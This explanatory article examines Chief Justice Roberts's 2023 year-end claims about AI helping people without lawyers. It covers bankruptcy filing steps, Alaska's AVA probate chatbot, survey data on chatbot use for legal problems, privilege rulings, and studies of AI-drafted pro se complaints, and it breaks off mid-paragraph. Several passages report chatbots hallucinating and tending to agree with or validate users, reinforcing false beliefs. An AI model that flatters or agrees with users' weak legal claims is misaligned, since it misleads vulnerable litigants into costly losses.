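# John Roberts on AI and access to justice in his 2023 year-end report

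## What did Roberts say AI could do for people without lawyers?

On 31 December 2023, John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, published his yearly report on the federal courts, which focused on artificial intelligence. Much of it dealt with judges and lawyers, but in one paragraph he wrote that AI can help people who need something from a court and cannot afford a lawyer. Elsewhere in the report, he wrote that AI serves an official aim of the federal courts, quick and inexpensive justice.

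### A custom with no legal force

No statute, regulation or rule requires a chief justice to write a year-end report. Steve Vladeck, in *8. The Chief Justice's Year-End Report*, traces the custom to Chief Justice Warren Burger, who issued the first formal report on 3 January 1976 to put the judiciary's concerns before Congress. Howard Wasserman (2022), in *Civil Procedure in the Chief Justice's Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*, traces it further back, to a speech Burger gave to the American Bar Association in August 1970. In that speech Burger complained of "cracker barrel corner grocer methods and equipment" in a "supermarket age", so a report about technology has a precedent near the start of the tradition.

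Burger and his successor, William Rehnquist, used the reports to make requests of Congress. Roberts stopped doing so in 2009, and since early in his tenure he has usually told a historical anecdote and then pursued one theme. The 2023 report, his 19th according to U.S. Courts' *Chief Justice Roberts Issues 2023 Year-End Report* (2023), follows this pattern. It starts with the electrification of rural America, then covers typewriters, photocopiers and electronic filing before turning to AI. The head of the federal judiciary can use such a report to tell judges, lawyers and reporters what he expects, but the report cannot change a rule or pay for a program.

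### Who goes without a lawyer

Access to justice means the ability of people to get a legal problem heard and fairly resolved, whatever their means. In the United States it is mostly a problem of civil law: evictions, debts, custody, benefits. The government must supply a lawyer to a criminal defendant who cannot afford one, but in civil cases there is generally no such right. A person who goes ahead alone is a self-represented litigant, which NCSC's *New Definitions and Counting Rules For Cases with SRLs* defines as a party who argues his or her own case in court without an attorney. (NCSC is the National Center for State Courts. Many courts still use the Latin term, pro se.)

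Many people never reach court. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC, 2022), which Congress created in 1974 and which funds legal aid nationwide, commissioned a survey of more than 5,000 adults in late 2021. In the past year, 74 percent of low-income households (those at or below 125 percent of the federal poverty line) had faced at least one civil legal problem. Low-income people got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of the problems that substantially affected their lives. That was still the newest survey figure in April 2026, when *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026) reported that the legal aid groups LSC funds turn away 49 percent of the eligible people who come to them.

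Cost explains only part of this unmet need. People with incomes of at least four times the poverty line did not get enough help for 78 percent of their substantial problems, compared with 92 percent for low-income people. Of the low-income people who had not sought help for some problem, 46 percent gave cost as a reason. Roberts wrote only about people who cannot afford a lawyer, so even if he is right about them, much of the unmet need has other causes.

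Inside the courts, lawyers are unevenly spread. In roughly three of four civil cases at least one side has none, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Experience With State Courts Highlights Areas for Improvement* (2025). The side without one is usually the side that somebody is suing. Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) gives the split for cases filed in the year to June 2026. In the county courts, whose civil work is mainly debt collection, 17 percent of the parties who brought cases had no lawyer. Among the parties who had to respond, the figure was 96 percent. (The count leaves out Denver's county court.)

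Those are state courts, and Roberts heads the federal ones. In the year to September 2025, federal trial courts received 303,563 civil cases, of which 89,971, or 30 percent, were self-represented, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District*. More than half of the 89,971 were prisoners' petitions. Without prisoners, the share falls to 17 percent. Colorado's county courts alone had 174,580 unrepresented responding parties in a single year. That figure counts people rather than cases, but the difference in scale is large enough that if AI does help people without lawyers, most of the help will have to come in state courts.

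### The argument

Roberts makes his case for AI and access to justice in six sentences. Above the Law, a legal news site, reprinted all six, as did Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and typographer who went through the AI passages almost line by line.

Roberts began his argument by noting that courts have "a monopoly on many forms of relief", meaning the remedies a court can order for the person who asks. His example was bankruptcy, in which a federal judge must grant the release from debts. He then turned to people who cannot afford a lawyer. He did not state the link between the two points, but it is easy to infer. If only a judge can grant a remedy and the procedure is hard to follow without a lawyer, people who cannot pay for one may go without the remedy.

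Roberts wrote that "AI can help" people without lawyers through "new, highly accessible tools" that answer basic questions. For example, a person could learn from home where to get a court's templates and forms, how to complete them, and where to take them so that they reach the judge. Roberts concluded that such tools have "the welcome potential to smooth out any mismatch" between resources and urgent needs in the court system.

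The promise is modest, since Roberts's examples are all about paperwork. A person who got perfect answers to all three questions would end up with the right form, correctly completed, in the right courthouse. People also pay lawyers for advice on whether to file at all, what evidence to bring, whether to accept a settlement and what to say at the hearing. Roberts mentioned none of these, and he did not write that people with AI would win more often. His word "including" leaves the list open, so he may have had more in mind.

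Even so, paperwork is an obstacle. In the 2024 Pew Charitable Trusts poll of 2,016 adults, slightly more than half of those with court experience in their household had found the steps of the case and the forms at least a little hard to understand. Eighty percent agreed that a court upholds its impartiality when it explains such things. So most people would accept the help Roberts described from the court itself, and a clerk or a well-made website could give some of it without AI.

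In his last sentence, "available resources" might mean the litigant's money, the supply of lawyers and legal aid, or the courts' staff and budget. Mark Sherman (2024), in *John Roberts' annual report for the Supreme Court* for the Associated Press, took the sentence to be about people without much money. Butterick took Roberts to mean, at least in part, that courts short of resources would be keener on AI. The difference matters because a tool that saves a tenant a trip to the courthouse may not save the court any staff time or money.

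Roberts attributed the broad claim, that AI can increase access to justice, to "proponents of AI", who "tout" it, a verb that keeps some distance. He made the narrower claim, that AI can help people who cannot afford a lawyer, in his own voice and in the present tense, saying that the tools exist and provide answers. But he named none of them and gave no figures for how many people use them or how often the answers are right. He also did not specify the kind of AI. His examples elsewhere range from face recognition on phones to software that earns Bs on law school assignments. Generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that writes text in answer to a request, fits his description best, though a simpler program that walks a user through a form would also fit.

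### Four claims to test

Two of his other statements, one about legal research and one about the aims of civil procedure, are also relevant to people without lawyers. Together with the paragraph on access to justice, they contain four claims that evidence can support or weaken.

| Claim | Roberts's words | Who benefits | How firmly he put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools answer basic legal questions | tools that "provide answers to basic questions" | People who cannot afford a lawyer | As a present fact |
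| AI tools help with forms and filing | "how to fill them out, and where to bring them" | People who cannot afford a lawyer | As a present fact |
| AI makes legal research easier | "great potential to dramatically increase access to key information" | "Lawyers and non-lawyers alike" | As a potential, though an "obvious" one |
| AI advances the aims of Rule 1 | "Many AI applications indisputably assist the judicial system" | The judicial system | As beyond dispute |

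Rule 1 opens the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which have governed civil cases in the federal trial courts since 1938. It gives their purpose as the "just, speedy, and inexpensive determination of every action and proceeding", according to the official U.S. Courts page, *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. (Roberts wrote "resolution" instead of "determination", which changes little.) A December 2015 amendment made explicit that the parties, as well as the court, have a duty to pursue that purpose. According to Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), the change grew out of a finding that lawsuits end sooner and cost less when the two sides cooperate. Roberts devoted his 2015 year-end report to the 2015 amendments, including this one. SCOTUSblog reported at the time that he described them as an answer to "the most serious impediments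 to just, speedy, and efficient resolution of civil disputes".

The three goals in Rule 1 can conflict. Software that lets someone file a lawsuit in an evening makes filing speedy and inexpensive for that person, but the opponent and the judge still have to read the filing. Roberts did not say whose time and money he had in mind. He also gave no example of an application that passes the test, and Butterick objected to the word "indisputably" for that reason.

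### Cautions, and the place of judges

Directly after the paragraph on access to justice, Roberts wrote that any use of AI "requires caution and humility". His main example was hallucination, in which AI systems present false statements as fact. In 2023, this had led lawyers to submit briefs citing nonexistent cases. He reported a concern among legal scholars that people who type confidential information into an AI tool might later be unable to claim legal privilege, which protects certain communications from disclosure to an opponent. He noted concerns about bias and due process where criminal courts use AI to predict who will flee or reoffend. He also wrote that AI risks "invading privacy interests and dehumanizing the law".

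Roberts's warning about hallucinations is about lawyers. He did not connect it to the people without lawyers he discussed in the previous paragraph, who have less training than a lawyer to notice a false citation or a wrong deadline.

Roberts confidently predicted that "human judges will be around for a while". He noted that tennis tournaments now use cameras for line calls, but a ball is either in or out, whereas legal decisions often involve gray areas. Trial judges weigh a defendant's sincerity at sentencing, and appeal judges decide how the law should develop where it is still open. He also predicted that AI would significantly change judges' work, especially in the trial courts. He left the details to committees of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. Nearly three years later, their attempt to write rules for AI has stalled, and officials are "inching toward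 mothballing the prominent project", according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

### Reception

Many reporters were more interested in what Roberts had left out. Several stories that year had described undisclosed gifts and travel for Supreme Court justices, and Amy Howe noted in *AI won't displace human judges, but will affect judiciary, Roberts says*, the day the report came out, that he did not address them. Some of the reporters who led with AI led with its danger, as in CNN's *Roberts warns of AI dehumanizing the law in year end report*.

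Commentators disagreed about whether Roberts's balanced treatment of AI was a strength. *Calling Balls and Strikes on Artificial Intelligence with Justice Roberts*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, found him "neither alarmist about nor enraptured by AI". A columnist in The Akron Legal News' *Chief Justice Roberts weighs in on AI and the law* (2024) thought the essay "rather cogent". Joe Patrice of Above the Law called it "mealy-mouthed and non-committal" and said such an analysis might have been acceptable in 2014. Elie Mystal, in The Nation (2024), accused Roberts of skipping the important legal questions to ask whether a machine would take his job. Butterick found him "vague and detached" on AI, and worried that people of limited means would end up with an inferior, machine-made justice.

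Patrice's charge applies better to Roberts's cautions about AI than to his claims about its promise. Roberts did attribute several of his worries to unnamed scholars and studies. But he committed himself when he wrote "AI can help" and "indisputably", and he offered no evidence. The lack of evidence may have as much to do with the genre as with the subject. Vladeck (2026), in *201. Who is the Chief Justice's Audience?*, describes Roberts's reports in general as "remarkable only for their unremarkability".

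### What he has added since

Roberts has not taken up the subject again in a year-end report. His 2024 report was about threats to judicial independence, and it mentioned technology when discussing the bots that hostile states use to spread false stories, according to the Federalist Society's *A Coda on Judicial Independence*. The 2025 report was about the Declaration of Independence, according to Howe's *Chief justice's year-end report goes back to basics*. The next is due on 31 December 2026.

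At Georgetown University on 12 May 2025, Roberts told graduating law students that AI would revolutionize their profession. Bloomberg Government's *Chief Justice Roberts Says Court Criticism Shouldn't Be Personal* (2025) reported that he imagined an AI-written opinion in his own voice and called the prospect "a real brave new world", but did not expect a machine to decide whether a defendant goes to jail. At Rice University on 17 March 2026, he said people thinking about law school should realize "it's going to be a different job", because the way to get a legal research question answered will be to ask AI. "Now, AI will make mistakes, but so do young lawyers", he added, according to Rice University's *Inside the court*.

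Roberts does not discuss people without lawyers again in either account. The comparison with young lawyers is still a change of tone from 2023, when AI's errors were his first reason for caution. The comparison fits a law firm, where a senior lawyer can check a beginner's research before it reaches a judge, but a tenant who asks a chatbot how to answer an eviction notice usually has nobody to check the answer.

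## Can AI tools answer basic questions and help people file?

Roberts's bankruptcy example suits his argument because an uncomplicated case consists largely of forms and deadlines. Many people with little property file under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code. A trustee oversees the case, and the filer can receive a discharge, or release from debts, about three months after filing.

### A Chapter 7 case

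The first step below comes from U.S. Courts' *Filing Without an Attorney*, and the rest come from *Chapter 7 Information* by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Louisiana.

| Step | When | What a tool could do | What it leaves to the debtor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to file, and under which chapter | Before filing | Explain the options | Legal judgment |
| Take an approved credit counseling course | In the 180 days before filing | Find a provider | The course itself |
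| File the petition, and pay the fee or ask for a waiver or installments | Day 1 | Fill in the forms | Getting the papers to the court, with copies of an identity card and Social Security card |
| File schedules, statements and pay stubs | By day 14 | Fill in the forms from the debtor's records | Legal judgment about what the debtor can keep |
| Send the trustee the latest tax return | 7 days before the creditors' meeting | Send a reminder | Sending it |
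| State what will happen to secured debts, such as a car loan | Within 30 days of filing, or by the creditors' meeting if that is sooner | Fill in the form | Legal judgment |
| Answer questions under oath at the creditors' meeting | Days 20–40 | Rehearse likely questions | An appearance |
| Take a financial management course | Up to 60 days after the date first set for the meeting | Fill in the form that reports it | The course itself |
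| Agree to go on paying a debt in order to keep the property (optional) | The same 60 days | Explain the agreement | Legal judgment, and a court hearing for anyone who negotiated without a lawyer |
| Receive the discharge | From 60 days after the date first set for the meeting | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone objects |

A tool that explains and fills in forms can help at nearly every step, and it could prevent some expensive mistakes. A person who files for bankruptcy before taking the counseling course may lose both the case and the filing fee, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Ohio. A chatbot could prevent this by mentioning the course before the person files.

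The decisions are harder than the forms. U.S. Courts lists nine ways a lawyer can help with a bankruptcy. Six are advice about a choice or its consequences, such as whether to file at all, whether the person will keep a home or car, and whether to keep paying creditors in the meantime, and only one is help with the forms. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Connecticut, a discharge does not cover most student loans, so someone who owes mainly student loans could complete every form perfectly and still owe nearly all of the money.

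Roberts also wrote that anyone who wants a discharge "must see a federal judge". This is true only in that the court must issue the order. A typical Chapter 7 debtor never meets the judge unless somebody objects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands, and the trustee runs the creditors' meeting. An exception arises when a debtor chooses to sign an agreement to keep paying a debt and had no lawyer in the negotiation. A judge must then hold a hearing, which a form-filling tool does not replace, and decide whether the agreement is in the debtor's best interest.

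### Filing from home

Roberts wrote that people could get help with court forms "all without leaving home". Read narrowly, the phrase covers only getting answers, so a person could learn at home where to take the forms and then take them there. If it also promises filing from home, it conflicts with the federal rules. According to the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), lawyers generally have to file electronically, but people without lawyers generally have to file by other means unless a court order or local rule lets them use the electronic system.

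More than two thirds of the 94 federal district courts allow self-represented people to file electronically at least case by case, according to a February 2025 report listed on the Federal Judicial Center's *Fed. R. Civil P. 5* page. Bankruptcy courts, the setting for Roberts's example, rarely give debtors the same access. Some instead accept petitions through online self-representation systems, which were in use by 2022 and were developed independently of ChatGPT. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania announced one in April 2026 in *Submitting a Bankruptcy Package Electronically (eSR)*.

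In western Louisiana, a debtor without a lawyer can file in person, by mail or, in Lafayette, in a drop box. The creditors' meeting takes place on Zoom, so a debtor who files by mail could probably get a discharge without leaving home, if both courses are available remotely. Lawyers get immediate electronic notice of a court's orders, while people who file on paper have to wait for the mail. Lawyers can also file until midnight. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center found that nearly a third of responses in district courts arrived after 5 p.m., when clerks' counters are usually shut.

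In August 2026, the Judicial Conference's rules committee proposed reversing the default so that self-represented people could file electronically unless a local rule or court order barred them. A court that barred them as a group would have to make reasonable exceptions or offer another electronic way to file and receive notices, such as email or an upload page. Judges could still exclude an individual who abused the system. Committee members had worried about inappropriate filings, cybersecurity and the burden on clerks, but staff in courts that already offered electronic access generally liked it, partly because they handled less paper.

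The public can comment until 15 February 2027, and the change could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest, almost five years after Roberts's report. The judiciary was already looking at the problem when he wrote, having begun the study behind the change in December 2021. Better AI does not remove the obstacle, because it is a rule about who may use a filing system.

### Alaska's probate chatbot

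Alaska's state courts have built a tool very close to the one Roberts described. The Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, is a chatbot that answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The National Center for State Courts provided the first grant, and LawDroid, a legal technology company, developed the software. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the center, said in NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) that AVA "was supposed to be a three-month project". By then the work had taken well over a year and three months.

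The delay came mostly from trying to make AVA accurate. Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, said she usually tells her staff to release a workable product and improve it later. She held AVA to a higher standard because people would act on its answers, and a wrong one could damage a family or an estate. To limit errors, the software first retrieves relevant passages from the court's self-help pages, and a language model then writes an answer from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. In testing, the models still gave answers that didn't come from those pages. When asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Souza said the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used. LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, then worked to confine AVA to the relevant parts of the court's probate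 material.

The team wrote 91 questions to test AVA and judged its answers for accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid made corrections, according to the Court Leader's Advantage Podcast (2026). The full test took too much staff time to repeat, so the team cut it to 15 questions, according to the podcast, or 16, according to NBC News. They chose some that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some that people would probably ask often.

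A test this short is a weak check. If the 16 questions were a random sample, a perfect score would still be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an error rate as high as 17 percent. A perfect score on 91 questions would lower that ceiling to about 3 percent. The team deliberately chose hard questions, which makes the short test somewhat better than this arithmetic suggests. The problem will recur, because Martin expects to need regular checks as AI companies retire old models and release new ones. NBC News noted that hallucinations had become less common even in the preceding months, so a chatbot built today might well do better than AVA did in 2025, but someone at the court would still have to read its answers to find out.

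The questions themselves are revealing about what counts as basic. The published list, *AVA Test Questions* (2026), has numbers up to 89. Four of the questions ask where to file, and none asks how to fill in a form. Far more of them mix law with a family's particular trouble:

- "My uncle won't leave my mom's house after she passed"
- "Which creditors do I pay first?"
- "I think the personal representative is lying about the will."
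- "My husband hits me."

Some questions have short factual answers. Others call for advice that a court may not give, or urgent help that has nothing to do with probate. If the team guessed well what people would ask, Roberts's three examples, all about forms, cover a small part of what people want to know.

The courts released AVA in January 2026. It gives legal information only about Alaska probate estates, according to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*. It cannot tell people what to do in their case, review a form they have filled in or file anything. Each answer links to its source pages, and the court asks users to check the answer against them. Marz had wanted AVA to match what the court's human facilitators do for people who call, but she gave up that goal because of inaccurate and incomplete answers. "It was just so very labor-intensive to do this," she said.

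AVA appears to have stayed in service. In May 2026 the Alaska Court System still offered it on its self-help site, with no notice of a pause. The website Techdatorom (2026) reported on 3 January that the court had switched AVA off after complaints about errors, but the report is not credible. It said AVA launched in November 2025, although NBC News reported the same day that AVA had not yet launched. It also said the court did not store conversations, but the court keeps transcripts.

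Courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota are taking a similar approach, building a Litigant Portal with the Free Law Project, a nonprofit. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) explains that users can click through a fixed series of steps or put questions to an AI assistant that draws on the same court-approved content. Frank spent part of the summer watching people without lawyers at clerks' windows and in courtrooms. She writes that a decision tree cannot show what happens when someone arrives with the wrong form, a nearly dead phone and a hearing in twenty minutes.

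### What people ask ordinary chatbots

Most people with a legal problem don't have a tool like AVA, but they can use ChatGPT. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a British survey of how many people use chatbots for legal help. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3 percent) had used a chatbot for help with it.

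Among people aged 18 to 24 with a recent legal problem, 26 percent had used a chatbot, compared with 10 percent of those aged 55 to 64. Users were also more likely than non-users to be male and to have a job. JUSTICE concludes that women, older people and the unemployed are not benefiting equally, and that the gap may be widening for them. The sample came from an online survey panel, so it probably misses many of the people with the least access to technology.

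Seventy-seven of the users shared their conversations. They asked about faulty goods, deposits, evictions, dismissals and debts, mostly matters that legal aid does not cover. Many wanted to know their rights or what to expect in court. Others wanted a complaint letter written or improved, or a lawyer's email put into "normal person language". One person, facing a bailiff over council tax on a home they had left months before, asked for a phone script. These are useful services, and several go beyond the paperwork in Roberts's examples.

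Many people also wanted comfort, and here JUSTICE sees a danger. There is evidence that training chatbots to be warm and validating makes them more likely to make mistakes and to reinforce false beliefs, so a frightened person who asks for sympathy and legal help together may get worse help. (AVA's testers had the opposite complaint. They were tired of condolences, and the team removed them.)

The survey shows that people use chatbots for legal problems. JUSTICE leaves the quality of the replies, and what happened to people who acted on them, to later research. Developers' own accuracy figures are a poor substitute for that research because they depend heavily on which questions the testers chose. Thomson Reuters, for example, describes a team that got its legal chatbot to "a 99% accuracy rate in legal conversations". The Alaska courts have said they may invite outside organizations to audit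 AVA's answers and publish a report, which would be better evidence for Roberts's claim than developers' figures.

### Legal advice without a license

US states forbid the unauthorized practice of law, meaning legal advice or representation by anyone without a license, and each state defines it differently. Federal law also limits who can help with bankruptcy. People who are not lawyers may prepare a bankruptcy petition for a customer, but only by entering information into the forms. They may not answer legal questions, and neither may judges or court staff. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Maryland includes "Helping you complete forms" in its definition of legal advice, which only attorneys can give. That definition covers one of Roberts's three examples, telling people how to fill out court forms.

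Selling legal software can count as practicing law without a license. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the seller of a bankruptcy website had done this, because the program chose which property customers should claim the right to keep and where to enter their information.

Such rules help explain why courts confine their own chatbots to general information. A general-purpose chatbot will usually discuss whether someone should file for bankruptcy, but no court has checked its answers. The most closely supervised tools are therefore the least useful for the most important decisions, which gives people facing those decisions a reason to use unsupervised ones.

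### Who else can read the conversation

Good bankruptcy advice depends on a person's income, debts and property, but the Alaska Court System tells AVA's users never to enter personal or financial information. People often share this information with commercial chatbots, which raises the concern about disclosure that Roberts reported.

In February 2026, two federal courts reached different results on whether a person's AI material is protected from disclosure. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that legal privilege did not protect documents that a fraud defendant had made with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the company's privacy policy gave the defendant no good reason to expect confidentiality, and that the defendant's lawyers had not asked him to make the documents. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan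 refused to make a woman representing herself hand over material about her use of AI. He treated it as work product, material that a party prepares for a lawsuit and can usually keep from the other side. He reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, so typing into it does not amount to showing one's notes to an opponent.

The Michigan ruling better fits the people Roberts had in mind. But it does not bind other courts, and work-product protection covers only what someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit. A person who tells a chatbot about missed payments months before expecting a lawsuit may not have that protection.

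### Lesser justice, or none

Butterick connected Roberts's bankruptcy example to his worry that people of limited means would get an inferior kind of justice. He asked who would be accountable if a chatbot hallucinated something damaging: the court that recommended it, the company that made it or the person who used it. In practice, the user is the first to suffer. A debtor who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's advice risks losing the case, just like a debtor who forgot it. A client whose lawyer makes the same mistake can at least sue the lawyer or complain to the bar.

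The usual reply is that few of these people could have had a lawyer anyway. Hagan and Groff (2024), in *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap*, point out that the share of low-income Americans' legal needs that go unmet rose from 86 to 92 percent in five years, despite the efforts of legal aid groups and court help centers. For people who would otherwise get no help, even a fallible tool may be an improvement.

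The British survey suggests that few chatbot users would otherwise have no help. Only 6 percent of them, about 14 people, had relied on the chatbot alone. On average, chatbot users had drawn on 3.7 sources of help, against 1.9 for everyone else. These sources included friends, search engines and government websites. For many people, then, the fair comparison is between a chatbot and a web search. Chatbot users were less likely than others to have consulted a solicitor (33.9 percent against 44.6 percent), but the survey cannot show whether they chose the chatbot over a solicitor or used it because they could not get one.

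Butterick's objection is strongest where a tool replaces human help that already exists. Under one setup, 20 questions to AVA cost about 11 cents, and a court with a tight budget could be tempted to use it instead of a staffed helpline. Alaska's experience is a reason not to, since Marz concluded that the chatbot could not yet do what her facilitators do. A developer named Mohan, who discussed a Texas legal aid group's three chatbots with the Legal Services Corporation, called the idea of AI replacing a person in the whole transaction "a little overblown". He wanted the technology to make the staff's work easier so they could serve more people.

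## Are more people going to court without lawyers, and do they do better?

Many more people now sue in federal court without a lawyer than when Roberts wrote. Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that the self-represented share of civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, had stayed near 11 percent for about twenty years. It was still 11.4 percent in the fiscal year to September 2023, then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. The number of such cases reached 41,490 in fiscal 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022.

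### Plaintiffs in simpler cases

Almost all of the growth comes from people who bring cases. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025. Those in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. In state courts, as the Colorado figures show, the person without a lawyer is usually the one being sued. That person is in court with or without AI, so filing counts cannot show whether AI helps them.

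Shah and Levy also split 86 categories of case into two groups by how often people went without a lawyer before ChatGPT. The self-represented share rose sharply in categories where this was already common, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely changed in patent, product liability and insurance cases. They call the groups "simple" and "complex", which can mislead, since a civil rights case can be very hard to win. But the simple cases are easier to start. Nearly two thirds of them fall in categories for which the federal courts publish a template complaint, and none of the complex cases do.

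The growth was extreme in Vermont, where self-represented cases in federal court rose from 51 in fiscal 2022 to 1,121 in 2024. In 2023, immigrants whose applications had been stuck for years began sharing instructions online for asking the court to order the immigration agency to decide. The writer of one popular Reddit guide had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a petition, then paid a lawyer $150 through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, to polish it. Vermont adds less than half a percentage point to the national share, but it is one of the few places where people described using AI to file.

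### Signs of AI in the complaints

To look for AI more widely, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose every year, from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, and it comes from a public archive with relatively few complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, so the rate among those plaintiffs may well be higher than 18 percent.

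In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied 12,842 complaints from 2018 to 2025, all filed by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and "other statutory" cases, the categories where self-representation had grown most. He scored each complaint on three features of AI prose: more even sentence lengths, more words that AI systems overuse, and a more varied vocabulary. He counted a complaint as AI-like if its average rank on the three was above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so he subtracted the earlier rate. After the subtraction, the AI-like share was 13.9 percent for free-form complaints and 4.3 percent for those on court forms.

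The score is easy to inspect, but it cannot prove whether someone used AI to write a particular complaint. Presumably, some people in the AI-like group used no AI, and some in the comparison group used it without being detected.

Estimates of this kind also depend heavily on method. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026), one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own estimate against filings with invented citations, which almost certainly involved AI. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The study left out debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

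### What happens to the cases

Shah and Levy compared how self-represented cases ended before and after ChatGPT's release. They counted only cases that closed within 180 days, so that recent cases had the same time to finish as older ones.

| Outcome within 180 days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
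| Self-represented party won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that little has changed. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said it is "sort of unclear" whether people are getting more access to justice in substance. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of their paper, finds a possible improvement in the same figures, because people lost less often and settled more often.

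Any improvement is small. A plaintiff whose case a judge dismisses usually gets nothing, just like one who loses, and the combined share of these two outcomes fell only from 79 to 76 percent. The records also don't show what the settlements were worth.

Even so, the figures suggest that AI has not mostly brought in hopeless cases. By spring 2025, about 2,000 more self-represented cases per quarter were closing within 180 days than before ChatGPT. Dismissals by judges made up roughly 1,300 of that increase, or around 65 percent, which is not far above the old dismissal rate. Settlements made up about 500, or a quarter.

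Cohen-Sasson's results are less favorable to AI. Among freely written complaints, the AI-like ones cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 for the rest, though this count doesn't measure whether the cited cases exist or support the argument. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the AI-like complaints, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. The AI-like cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered.

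He found no detectable difference in win rates, but his data were very unlikely to reveal one. Plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the AI-like cases that reached a clear judgment, compared with 8.4 percent of the others. The AI-like group had only 47 such judgments, of which plaintiffs won three. His rates look higher than Shah and Levy's because he divided wins by judgments, not by all closed cases.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the AI-like complaints made up about 18 percent of the closed cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison. A dismissal rate 7.5 points higher in a group that size raises the overall rate by little more than one point, which would be hard to see in Shah and Levy's totals.

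Cohen-Sasson suggests two possible reasons why complaints with more law in them do worse. The first is that federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and chatbots may be better at producing legal prose than at building a case from one person's circumstances. The second is that AI may have removed a "friction filter", the work of drafting that used to stop some people with weak claims. A lawyer might have advised them not to sue, whereas chatbots tend to agree with their users. His data cannot separate these explanations.

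James Tyminski, a defense lawyer in Ohio, told Law360 Pulse about a case in which he opposed a plaintiff who had no lawyer. She filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes she drafted with AI. The court struck most of them and then threw out the case. Tyminski thought that with a lawyer "she would have recovered something".

### Who the new plaintiffs are

Roberts wrote about people who cannot afford a lawyer. The court records don't list incomes, so Cohen-Sasson used fee waivers as a rough substitute. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, but a judge can let people file without prepaying if they declare they cannot afford it. Among self-represented plaintiffs, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3 percent before ChatGPT to 35.9 percent after. Waivers were no more common among AI-like complaints than among others, beyond what chance could explain.

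The poorest plaintiffs account for some of the growth, but not most of it. Self-represented filings rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. Applying the two waiver rates to those averages gives about 550 more waiver cases a quarter, or roughly one-fourth of the increase. The other plaintiffs could pay the $405 filing fee, but many of them probably could not have paid the thousands of dollars a lawyer would charge.

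Others could not get a lawyer for different reasons. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, told Law360 Pulse that he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before suing four universities that had rejected his son. He alleges discrimination against Asian Americans. Some lawyers, he said, did not want to take on such wealthy opponents. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. "AI is a game changer", he said, for people like him who speak English as a second language and have no legal training.

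Many of the AI users also seem to be new to litigation. Among plaintiffs with AI-like complaints, 79.4 percent had not appeared earlier in Cohen-Sasson's sample, compared with 70.2 percent of other plaintiffs. This makes it less likely that a few frequent litigants account for the AI-like complaints, although he could not see cases outside his sample.

### Why cheaper drafting brings more lawsuits

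*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) presents a simple model of the decision to sue. All three authors work for micro1, which produces tests of legal AI, but their findings about courts do not rely on those tests. In the model, a person with a claim can hire a lawyer, sue alone or do nothing. The payoff from suing is the chance of winning times the value of the claim, minus the cost.

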